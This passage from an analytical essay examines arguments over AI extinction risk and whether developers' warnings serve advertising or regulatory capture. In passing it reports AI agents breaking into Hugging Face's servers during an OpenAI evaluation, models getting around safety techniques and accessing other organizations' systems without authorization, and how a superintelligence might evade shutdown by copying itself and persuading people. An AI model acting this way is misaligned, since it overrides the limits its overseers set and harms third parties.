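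LeCun proposes building safety limits into a system's objectives from the start. That would work if developers could state the right limits and make the system respect them. The case for the danger begins with the question of whether they can, and his proposal assumes that they can.

### Capability is not power

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor have developed the most detailed argument that AI will transform society slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" despite the enormous changes that followed. The word is meant to deny that AI is something like a separate species with a will of its own. Their reasoning about the danger runs roughly as follows:

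- Researchers can invent new methods quickly, but companies need longer to turn the methods into useful products, and people and organizations need longer still to adopt the products and reorganize around them.
- A more capable system has more power over the world only if people give it access to things that matter, or fail to keep it away from them.
- People can keep control of that access without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs".
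- The large effects of AI, good and bad, will therefore take decades to arrive, and society will have time to respond.

Factories show how slow reorganization can be. Before electricity, a large steam engine drove all the machines in a building through belts and gears. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. Narayanan says the benefits came after some 40 years, when owners had learned to bring power wherever they needed it and had rearranged the building around an assembly line. The change also required new ways of hiring and training workers, and new labor laws. He expects companies to need a similar period to make full use of AI.

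*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, sets out the objection that the profit motive and the race between the United States and China will push AI through such obstacles faster. This is plausible for software that a company can install in an afternoon, but less so for medical treatments, where clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years however capable the drug's designer was.

A more serious problem is that some dangers can arise before organizations adopt the technology. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the labor market but not of the risks. In their answer, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they agree that an attacker can skip the slow process of organizational adoption. They explain that they never meant slow adoption to be a protection against misuse, and that they rely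 instead on resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, they want the government to help hospitals, schools and power grids find weaknesses in their software, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic biological materials.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as "normal technology", prefer building resilience to restricting the most capable models. They think restrictions would gain a few months at most, because developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only that far behind. They also admit that governments have done little so far to build resilience and that the transition will not be smooth by default. Citing "normal technology" as proof that AI-assisted attacks are decades away therefore misreads their argument.

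The loss of control raises a similar difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation inside OpenAI, and no customer had adopted them. One could reply that giving an agent tools and a possible route to the internet is already a kind of deployment. But then deployment could happen in an afternoon, and the decades of slow adoption would offer no protection against it.

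Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction also does not rule out what the people giving warnings fear. They describe what they regard as the median outcome and did not try to put probabilities on the others. Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction is compatible with their median. To answer Hubinger, they would have to show that the bad outcomes are very improbable, which is much harder than showing that a slow transition is the most likely outcome.

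Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main thesis but now state its limits more openly. In 2025 they rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios and wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He still denied that any event in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. After the attack on Hugging Face, he and Kapoor published more than 13,000 words on AI safety, seeking a middle ground between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers and treating control as a problem that needs further investment. This is more cautious in tone than the original essay, though needing more investment is different from needing a technical breakthrough.

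His exception brings Narayanan closer to some of his opponents than the titles of their essays suggest. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a 2026 lecture that AI cannot be treated as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. Both men's conclusions depend on whether progress stays continuous, and they disagree about whether it will. The anonymous reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* explains the disagreement differently, arguing that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may well explain some of its readership, but it is no reason to think the essay is wrong.

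### Human frailty and the chance to intervene

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed two further arguments, found mostly in newspapers and interviews, so that they could test them. The *argument from human frailty* is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with some human failing, such as a careless designer, a malicious user or a shortsighted regulator, so preventing these failings would prevent the catastrophe. On this view, society has good reasons to prevent them anyway, and so has little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent system takes over.

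Olson's explanation of the Hugging Face attack shows the appeal of this argument. She holds the people at OpenAI responsible because they had noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. She thinks better management might have prevented the attack, and her explanation does not require a theory of superintelligence.

But the conclusion goes too far. A company must know which failings could lead to disaster to correct the ones that matter, and finding out may require studying the extreme scenarios that are unnecessary according to the argument. OpenAI's managers could hardly have chosen the right safeguards without some idea of what a large group of agents might do together. Swoboda and colleagues also question whether a human failing is always necessary. Several research teams could each act reasonably and still produce something dangerous when others combine their results.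 A defender could call the lack of coordination a failing too, but if every harm counts as a human failing by definition, the advice to prevent human failings gives no practical guidance. People may also be unable to overcome their limitations well enough, especially if they get only one chance with superintelligence.

The *checkpoints argument* is that people would have many chances to stop a superintelligent system before it could destroy humanity. They would first have to build it, give up control of the energy and chips it runs on, automate the economy and perhaps give it access to weapons. They could refuse at any of these points, or switch the system off. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote of an imagined doomsday computer that the way to deal with it was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, asked in 2016 whether people would not notice what was happening and turn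 the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, although he was thinking of malicious users.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints after superintelligence would work, because such a system could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. This reply is strong, but partly because of the definition. If "superintelligence" means a mind that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually everything, including persuasion and planning, we should expect people to be unable to stop it. Narayanan denies that intelligence alone confers this much power, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside the system. The later checkpoints may still work for weaker systems, which is a good reason to maintain the ability to shut those systems down.

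Refusing to build a superintelligent system looks more promising, but it requires people to recognize the danger in time and then cooperate. New models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and no laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in a 2023 letter. Altman and Musk supported Amodei's proposal in 2026, which is more support than the industry's leaders gave that letter, but it is far from a binding agreement.

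The checkpoints argument is also more compatible with the warnings than those who use it tend to assume. Its conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions. The signatories of the 2023 letter asked the laboratories to stop because they believed that too.

### Which disagreements time can settle

Some of these disputes are about facts that will be observable within a few years. Marcus's period of 24 to 36 months began in the summer of 2025, so by the summer of 2028 it should be clear whether developers have solved the problems on his list. Researchers can also repeat Narayanan's measurements of reliability. If reliability begins to rise as fast as accuracy has, one of his main reasons for expecting slow automation will be weaker.

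Self-improvement can also be tested. Narayanan's team has been giving AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that human researchers have solved but not yet published. The agents cannot look up the answer, and the people who judge their work have thought about the problem for months. Good results across many such problems would weaken his claim that AI lacks the judgment and creativity for research. Testing Thorstad's argument would instead require measuring whether progress speeds up as AI does more of the research, or whether the extra effort only makes up for harder problems.

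The prediction that society will adapt to AI over decades is also a factual claim, but nobody can check it soon. A slow economic transition up to 2030 would fit both Narayanan and Kapoor's view and the view of someone who expects AI to escape human control in 2032.

Other disputes are mainly about concepts, such as what "normal" should mean, whether a text generator "understands" a sentence, or how broadly to define a human failing. More data about AI would not settle them. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still seemed "pretty abnormal" to him. Narayanan replied that individuals, businesses and policymakers should all take the technology seriously. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* asks what role would remain for human brains if machines took over as much thinking as Narayanan allows. Watters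 (2026) also rejects the label, for very different reasons, in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on critical perspectives on AI in education.

The dispute over superintelligence is partly about the concept and partly about facts. Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. Narayanan thinks how well people perform most tasks depends on their learning and tools rather than their biology, so better AI also makes people more capable. He believes people who use AI can win a race against AI systems that act alone. Researchers could track that race in each field by giving the same task to an AI system and to a person working with one, and recording how often the person still improves the result.

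## The claim that warnings are advertising

Some skeptics focus on how the warnings affect sales more than on what AI can do. A company that says its product could end civilization is also saying the product is extraordinarily powerful. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, jokes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that if AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle a few work emails.

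### The steps of the argument

For the warnings to be advertising in the full sense, all of the following would have to be true:

- A company tells the public that its product could cause a catastrophe.
- Listeners infer that the product is powerful.
- They also infer that this power would be useful or profitable to them.
- Investors, customers or recruits respond, and the company gains more from them than it loses through frightened customers and stricter laws.
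- The company's executives expect this, and it is why they give the warning.

A critic can argue that warnings work as advertising without making any claim about the executives' intentions. Serazio, for example, thinks the warnings are part of the sale "intentional or not", and that the risks may also be real.

The claim that warnings are advertising is more plausible for warnings about misuse than for warnings about loss of control. A model that can help a criminal find weaknesses in a bank's software can help the bank find the same weaknesses, so a warning about misuse also describes a useful feature. A warning about loss of control describes a product that may not do what its owner wants. No bank would want an agent that might break into another company's servers, however skillfully it did so. For these warnings, the claim depends mostly on investors, who might still take them as a sign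 that the company is close to something enormously valuable and assume that its engineers will learn to control it later.

### From "criti-hype" to the stock market

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product and thereby spreads them. He was complaining more about critics than companies. The journalist Joseph Bernstein similarly argued that alarm over disinformation supported Facebook's sales pitch, because advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. In 2023 Nirit Weiss-Blatt applied the idea to Sam Altman's warnings in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, concluding that "the paranoia is the marketing".

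Criticism is criti-hype only if the claims it repeats are inflated. Critics who said Facebook's advertising could swing elections were helping the company oversell its product only if the advertising could not do so. So to show that a warning about AI is criti-hype, a skeptic must first show that the product cannot do what the company claims.

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 fits the skeptics' claim well. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several paragraphs, in February but published only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and the decision to withhold it probably attracted more attention than the model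 would have on its own. But OpenAI had warned about spam and propaganda, not extinction, and either caution or a desire for publicity could explain its decision.

The argument returned in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos models. According to Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026), Anthropic said Mythos 5 was so good at finding exploitable bugs that it would give the most powerful version only to members of Project Glasswing, selected infrastructure providers and defenders including Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. They could use the model to find and repair holes in their own software. Everyone else got Fable 5, a version Anthropic had made safer for general release. The columnist used Vinsel's term for such warnings, but considered them sincere as well as a form of publicity.

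A restricted release gives defenders time to fix bugs before criminals find them, as a worried company would want. It also creates an exclusive product that most outsiders cannot test. Glasswing's members can test it, but one of them, Google, owns part of Anthropic and would profit from its success.

The danger claims may also have cost Anthropic business, since telling governments that a product is dangerous can lead them to restrict it. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Mythos and Fable for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, after hearing that people could get around Fable's safeguards. The government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Trump administration over military uses of its models, so its warnings were probably not the only cause.

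In July, after OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, John Thickstun of Cornell University told the Hindustan Times that this was "primarily a public-relations story". He saw it as part of a campaign that began with GPT-2. In his view, OpenAI says explicitly that its technology is dangerous, and implies that the technology is powerful and deserves large investments and a privileged status with regulators.

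OpenAI chose how to describe the incident, and Thickstun is right to treat its account as one side's version. But the break-in was real, and Hugging Face had disclosed it before OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, even thanked the Chinese developer Z.ai for a model that had helped in the defense. The publicity also had a serious downside for OpenAI, because within days US lawmakers moved to require a kill switch that would let the government turn off AI tools.

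The planned stock market listings gave critics a more specific motive to point to. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus. That month, the technology writer Karl Bode argued in *Selling You The End Of The World* that news reports of Anthropic calling for a pause in AI development were "a lot of free marketing". He also noticed that the company had not really called for a pause. It had written only that slowing down would probably be good if everyone could be made to do so together. So some of the free marketing came from journalists exaggerating what Anthropic wrote.

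In September Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors before the listings and the midterm elections. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* also carried the companies' replies. Anthropic said it had been asking for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training its most advanced models.

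Rolfes thinks the companies are presenting themselves as the safest bet, which differs from the sales pitch Serazio describes. The attack on Hugging Face was a good advertisement for OpenAI if investors pay for power, but a terrible one if they pay for safety. Rolfes follows these companies for a living, so his view of what investors want deserves some weight, but he offered no measurement of how investors had responded.

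### Whether fear sells

Serazio studied more than seventy commercials for AI. The themes he found included entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, with examples such as AI organizing a book club and writing a child's fan letter. If fear sold AI to the general public, some advertiser would probably have used it in a commercial by now.

Investors and large businesses may respond to warnings differently from the public. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* suggests that portraying AI as immensely powerful helps with fundraising but makes "a scary pitch to consumers". Several AI chief executives told the outlet privately that they feared a public backlash strong enough to drive a movement to ban AI. If they are right, a warning could help a company with investors but harm it with voters and consumers, and the claim that warnings are advertising would require the gain to exceed the loss.

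The public's view of risk makes it harder for warnings to work as advertising. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany to each rate 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. People valued a prospect more if they saw more benefit in it (standardized coefficient 0.71) and less if they saw more risk (−0.50). If these figures described cause and effect, a warning that raised the perceived risk by one standard deviation would also have to raise the perceived benefit by about 0.7 of a standard deviation to keep people from valuing the prospect less.

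Earlier research found that people who consider a technology risky usually consider it less beneficial, so a warning might lower the perceived benefit rather than raise it. But Brauner and colleagues surveyed members of the public about possible futures, and a company's purchasing manager comparing two products may think differently.

Warnings can increase demand in some settings. In experiments published in 1996, the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found that warning labels made violent television programs more attractive to viewers. Some viewers wanted the violence that the labels warned about, and they had little to lose by watching. A security team might be drawn to Mythos for a similar reason, since the team needs the ability that Anthropic warns about, and the restricted release adds the appeal of something most people cannot have. But a hospital buying software for patient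 records has to answer to patients, insurers and regulators, so a warning that the software may disobey instructions is unlikely to tempt it.

Some research covers how the stock market responds to news about AI risk, but not for the companies at issue here. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 to test whether stocks that move with a given kind of AI risk news earn different returns. Only the misinformation category had a reliable effect. The stocks most exposed to it earned about half a percentage point more per month than the least exposed, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. Coverage in that category peaked mainly because of news about AI laws and policy, so Shen thinks investors were responding to how clear future rules seemed.

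News about malicious use had no reliable effect. Shen obtained no usable measure for AI safety failures, the category closest to loss of control. The study also covers US stocks in general, so it cannot show what happens when a developer calls its own product dangerous.

Investors seem to respond to news about what AI can do. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory study, examines share prices around several announcements early that year, including one from Anthropic. After an announcement on February 24, share prices fell most at companies whose revenue was most directly threatened by faster modernization. These announcements were about AI's capabilities, so a company can impress investors by showing what its product can do, without warning of catastrophe.

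Sales figures give the argument little support either. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 145 percent in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 45 percent in the third, which ended with Amodei's and Coxon's warnings. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to users' dislike of several Claude models that year and to OpenAI's impressive competing model. The September warnings came too late to affect much of the quarter, and nobody knows what sales would have been without them. A better test would give two randomly chosen groups of business buyers the same product description, add a warning for one group, and compare their offers.

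### The executives who play the danger down

In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely reasoned that if stories about extinction served the technology industry, most of its leaders would be telling them. He collected their public statements and found that Elon Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company who explicitly called AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called the fear of an AI takeover more hysterical than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had compared the technology to a microwave oven. Their companies were among the most valuable in the world, so they evidently had not needed warnings of extinction to succeed.

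Lovely also pointed to Altman, who in 2015, before OpenAI existed, called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. By November 2023 Altman was saying that he did not think everyone would go extinct, and he did not mention extinction in a hopeful essay in September 2024. During those years OpenAI had grown from an idea into a company that needed billions of dollars, so if fear was the best way to raise money, Altman would have had more reason to invoke it. A skeptic could reply that fear is most useful to a young company, which needs attention and engineers, and becomes a liability once regulators take an interest. Lovely thought that companies no longer needed doomsday fears to attract investors, if they ever had.

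His test works well against the claim that the whole industry promotes fear for profit, but less well against the narrower claim that fear helps companies that sell frontier models and depend on outside investors. Nvidia sells chips to all of them and would lose business in a slowdown, while Meta and Microsoft have other large sources of income. Amazon is a partial counterexample even to the narrower claim, because it had invested in Anthropic by then, yet its founder, Jeff Bezos, had called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. Sincere belief would also produce much the same pattern, since people who believed early on that AI could transform or destroy the world were more likely than others both to found companies to build it and to warn about it.

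The test is less decisive in 2026, because leaders who play down the danger are no longer so clearly in the majority. Altman is warning again, Demis Hassabis has called for a watchdog for frontier AI, and Meta's chief AI officer has said that people could lose control of superintelligence. But the industry is divided. Huang told Trump, in a call he took on stage, that there had been too much alarmism about AI, and 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter in July urging governments not to regulate in a way that would "drive innovation overseas".

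Altman's tone hardened while OpenAI was considering a listing, but also after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the timing fits both explanations. Listings don't explain some of the other warnings well. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has been a public company for years. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay three months after SpaceX had raised $75 billion in its own listing, but he had another interest in Anthropic's success. Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for computing power from his AI business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. OpenAI planned to delay its listing until 2027.

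Nadella gave a warning in July that looks much more like advertising. He told businesses that, besides paying for AI, they have to reveal proprietary knowledge to make it useful. The Hindustan Times pointed out that Microsoft would benefit if companies took his advice. A commercially useful warning usually describes a danger that the speaker's product helps customers avoid. Amodei's case for Anthropic partly fits this description, because he has argued that a responsible company should build the most powerful AI before less careful competitors do. But he also warns about the models his own company makes.

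### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026. On November 18 it priced its shares at $83, above its announced range, and raised $81.3 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) describes the offering as the largest IPO on record. The shares opened the next day 34 percent above the offer price. That day Amodei published a message that listed losing control of AI among the risks. He promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

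Investors still bought the shares, but the sale doesn't show whether they did so because of the warnings or in spite of them. Anthropic's expected valuation had fallen from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, a period that included the most dramatic warnings. Yeni Şafak links the fall to slower growth and cheaper competitors. Thezvi remarks, half joking, that if Anthropic's AI kills everyone, its shares and its bonds will perform identically. An investor who takes extinction seriously has little financial reason to pay less for the shares, because no other investment would be worth anything either. A high share price is therefore almost no evidence of how likely investors think extinction is. They have more reason to worry about a smaller catastrophe, which could leave Anthropic facing lawsuits it cannot pay for.

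Anthropic's prospectus contains warnings that are unusual for a company selling shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company telling investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic also disclosed, she notes, that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

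These passages are weak evidence that Anthropic is sincere. US law requires companies to set out the risks for investors when they go public, and shareholders can sue if a company leaves out a serious risk and the harm then occurs. Anthropic's chief executive had been talking about catastrophe for years, so its lawyers would have wanted to include the risk whether or not anyone at the company believed in it.

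The warnings in the filing are also weak evidence of salesmanship, because a company that thought the subject would scare investors away would still have had to mention it. The length of the risk section means little either. Jay Ritter, who studies initial public offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists of risks are common. The second-longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, comes from Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that is not known for warning of catastrophe.

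The law gives a company more choice over what to emphasize, so its emphasis is more revealing. Thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, thinks Anthropic played the danger down quite a lot by mentioning existential risk only briefly, treating the problem of making AI pursue the right goals as mostly routine, and trying to sound as much as possible like a normal company. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings. Both can be right, since Mills is comparing the prospectus with other companies' filings, while Thezvi is comparing it with what he and many others in AI safety believe about the danger.

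If thezvi's reading is correct, Anthropic chose to sound less alarming than it could have in the document written for investors, which counts against the idea that fear sells to them. Lawyers' caution may explain part of this, but a company that considered the risk of extinction its best sales pitch would have had good reason to write more about it.

The prospectus does contain a sales pitch about safety. The Hindustan Times noted that Anthropic presents itself as best placed to deal with the risks, with a "different approach from that of a typical company". This is closer to Rolfes's idea of the safest bet than to Serazio's idea of fearsome power. But Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists a backlash against Anthropic's public positions among the risks the company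 disclosed. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the document has little about the risks to everyone else, which is to be expected of a form meant to protect investors. OpenAI's prospectus, when it comes, will allow a better comparison, because OpenAI will have worked under the same rules and had the same freedom over what to emphasize.

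## The claim that warnings are meant to keep competitors out through regulation

A company might also profit from its warnings if they persuade legislators to pass rules that it can afford to follow and its smaller rivals cannot. This charge of regulatory capture is easier to check than the claim about advertising, because some of what companies ask legislators to do is on the public record.

### How regulation can help an industry

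The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in 1971, when he argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He never used the term "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but people have linked the phrase with him ever since.

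Stigler argued that an industry may want rules from the government rather than money because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it. American oil refiners in his day had import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Half that sum in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but the refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer. Rules that control who may enter a business avoid this problem. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let any new major airline start since the board was created in 1938.

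An older industry can also use regulation against a newer one. In the early 1930s, railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Stigler compared all the states and found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads mostly carried long-distance freight, and where the roads were better. The first two factors reflect private interests, but a regulator who cared only about the public would also have considered road quality, so the same rule can serve both a lobby and a legitimate purpose.

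Stigler also noticed that politics tends to give small firms more influence than the market does. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8 percent. So his theory does not predict that regulation always favors the biggest companies. The exemptions for startups in recent AI laws fit his observation quite well.

Later economists have qualified the theory. An essay in ProMarket argues that Stigler overclaimed, especially in his most famous line. Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's ideas, pointed to rules that both protect the public and reduce competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective costs so much that large companies manage it far better than small ones, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many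 small banks to close. Showing that a rule hurts small firms does not show that the public would be better off without it. Few people would conclude, for example, that drug companies should stop testing their products.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked in the federal government, was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared that he would get rid of them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the example of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a moral reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers had money to help get them passed.

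The Baptists-and-bootleggers model doesn't require anyone to lie. The Baptists believe what they preach, and the bootleggers can keep quiet. Proof that bootleggers had paid for the campaign would not make the sermons less sincere or alcohol less harmful. In the case of AI, an academic could warn of extinction because he fears it, while a company supports the law he wants because it expects to gain.

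The same person can also play both parts. Yandle's second article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), described businesses that began to talk like environmentalists after governments agreed on the Kyoto climate treaty. The head of Enron's renewable energy division endorsed President Clinton's plan against global warming, which included $3.6 billion in tax credits, some of them for renewable energy. Yandle was sarcastic about such conversions, but the division stood to earn the same amount whether or not its head believed in global warming. An AI executive could likewise fear his own technology and still prefer a law that hurts his competitors.

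Yandle's second article also explains that bootleggers can be recognized by their interest mainly in the details of a rule. They would never have supported a ban on drinking on Sundays, because they wanted less competition, not less drinking. Yandle's favorite case from the 1970s is a clean air law that required expensive filters called scrubbers on all new coal plants, including those that burned clean coal. Environmental groups celebrated, and so did companies that mined dirty coal in the eastern states, because power plants could no longer avoid the cost of a scrubber by buying cleaner coal from competitors. His clues include rules that prescribe a particular technology and rules that treat newcomers more strictly than established firms. Someone who suspects an AI company of capture can therefore check whom the clauses it asks for would burden.

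### From Altman's testimony to Sacks's accusation

The charge against AI companies goes back largely to a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. He also wanted safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself and escaping, and audits by independent experts.

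This would have been the kind of control over entry that Stigler described, but Altman said he did not want it to apply to everyone. Startups, individual researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify, would face lighter rules. He thought computing power would be the easiest way to draw the line, but he preferred to draw it by capability, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He said the licenses were meant for future systems on the way to AGI, not for what models could do at the time.

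The exemption might have protected small developers only for a while. Models become cheaper to build as methods improve, so an open-source project that was far below a fixed capability threshold in 2023 could cross it a few years later. The project would then need a license, even if it had no revenue to pay for one. Altman expected a computing threshold would have to go up or down as developers found more efficient methods, so the scope of his proposal was also uncertain.

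When Senator Cory Booker asked about the concentration of corporate power, Altman saw dangers in having few companies at the frontier but also benefits, since the government would have fewer to watch. Marcus, another witness, was more worried and feared that a small group of companies could shape people's beliefs. But he too supported a safety review before large releases, although he had no frontier company to protect. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for 'incredible scrutiny' of major AI tech companies* emphasizes that Altman asked for most of the oversight to fall on the few companies that could train the largest models, including his own. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, preferred rules for particular uses of AI, as in the European Union's draft AI Act, and did not think a new agency was necessary.

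The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's model to AI in an essay the next month. He cast some of those who warned of AI as Baptists, and the company chiefs who would profit from a government-protected cartel as bootleggers. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain who had taught Altman at Stanford, made the accusation more directly. He told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* adds that he called this fear a weapon for lobbyists who wanted laws that would badly damage the open-source community. Business Insider quotes him calling the notion of extinction by AI a "bad idea", so he doubted the danger as well as the motives. At about the same time LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis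 and Amodei by name of lobbying to capture the regulation of their industry. He was then working for Meta, which gave its models away and would have been hurt by limits on doing so.

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, made this accusation in October 2025, writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming startups. Sacks was responding to a post by Jack Clark, who found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, sided with Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

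A week later, Amodei (2025) answered in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that hurting startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them are its customers. This is a good reply if Sacks meant startups that build products on Claude, but a weaker one if he meant startups that want to train their own models, since Anthropic would gain customers if those startups gave up.

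Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, when he warned that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Kahn thinks Sacks offers a false choice. He notes that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and that chains probably find the rules easier to follow, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but a restaurant is much cheaper to open than a frontier laboratory, so it is weak evidence about how many AI companies would survive.

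### What a fixed cost does to small companies

Critics worry about small developers because a fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose a law required every AI developer to hire safety staff, pay auditors and write reports, at a cost of $10 million a year whatever the developer's size. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion in August 2026, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg story that Kahn cites, so the law would cost a company of that size about 0.015 percent of its revenue. A startup with $50 million in revenue would spend 20 percent, which could easily be more than its whole profit.

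Now suppose legislators exempt every developer with less than $500 million in annual revenue:

| Annual revenue | Share spent without the exemption | Share spent with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $501 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |

The startup now has a tiny advantage over the company with $65 billion. Companies just above the threshold are worst off. They pay 2 percent of their revenue, about 130 times the giant's share. If such a company keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, the law costs it a fifth of that profit. An exemption can therefore protect startups and still put a medium-sized developer at a disadvantage just as it is starting to catch up.

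Real costs are not completely fixed, since a company with more models has more to test. They also depend on the law's form. Publishing a safety plan causes little delay, but waiting for a license could be very expensive. If every new model had to wait three months for approval, a company whose best model is replaced by a better one within a few months would lose much of its income. Long waits could hurt the largest developers too, because they release the most valuable models. But they could rely on revenue from their older models in the meantime, which a new company could not do.

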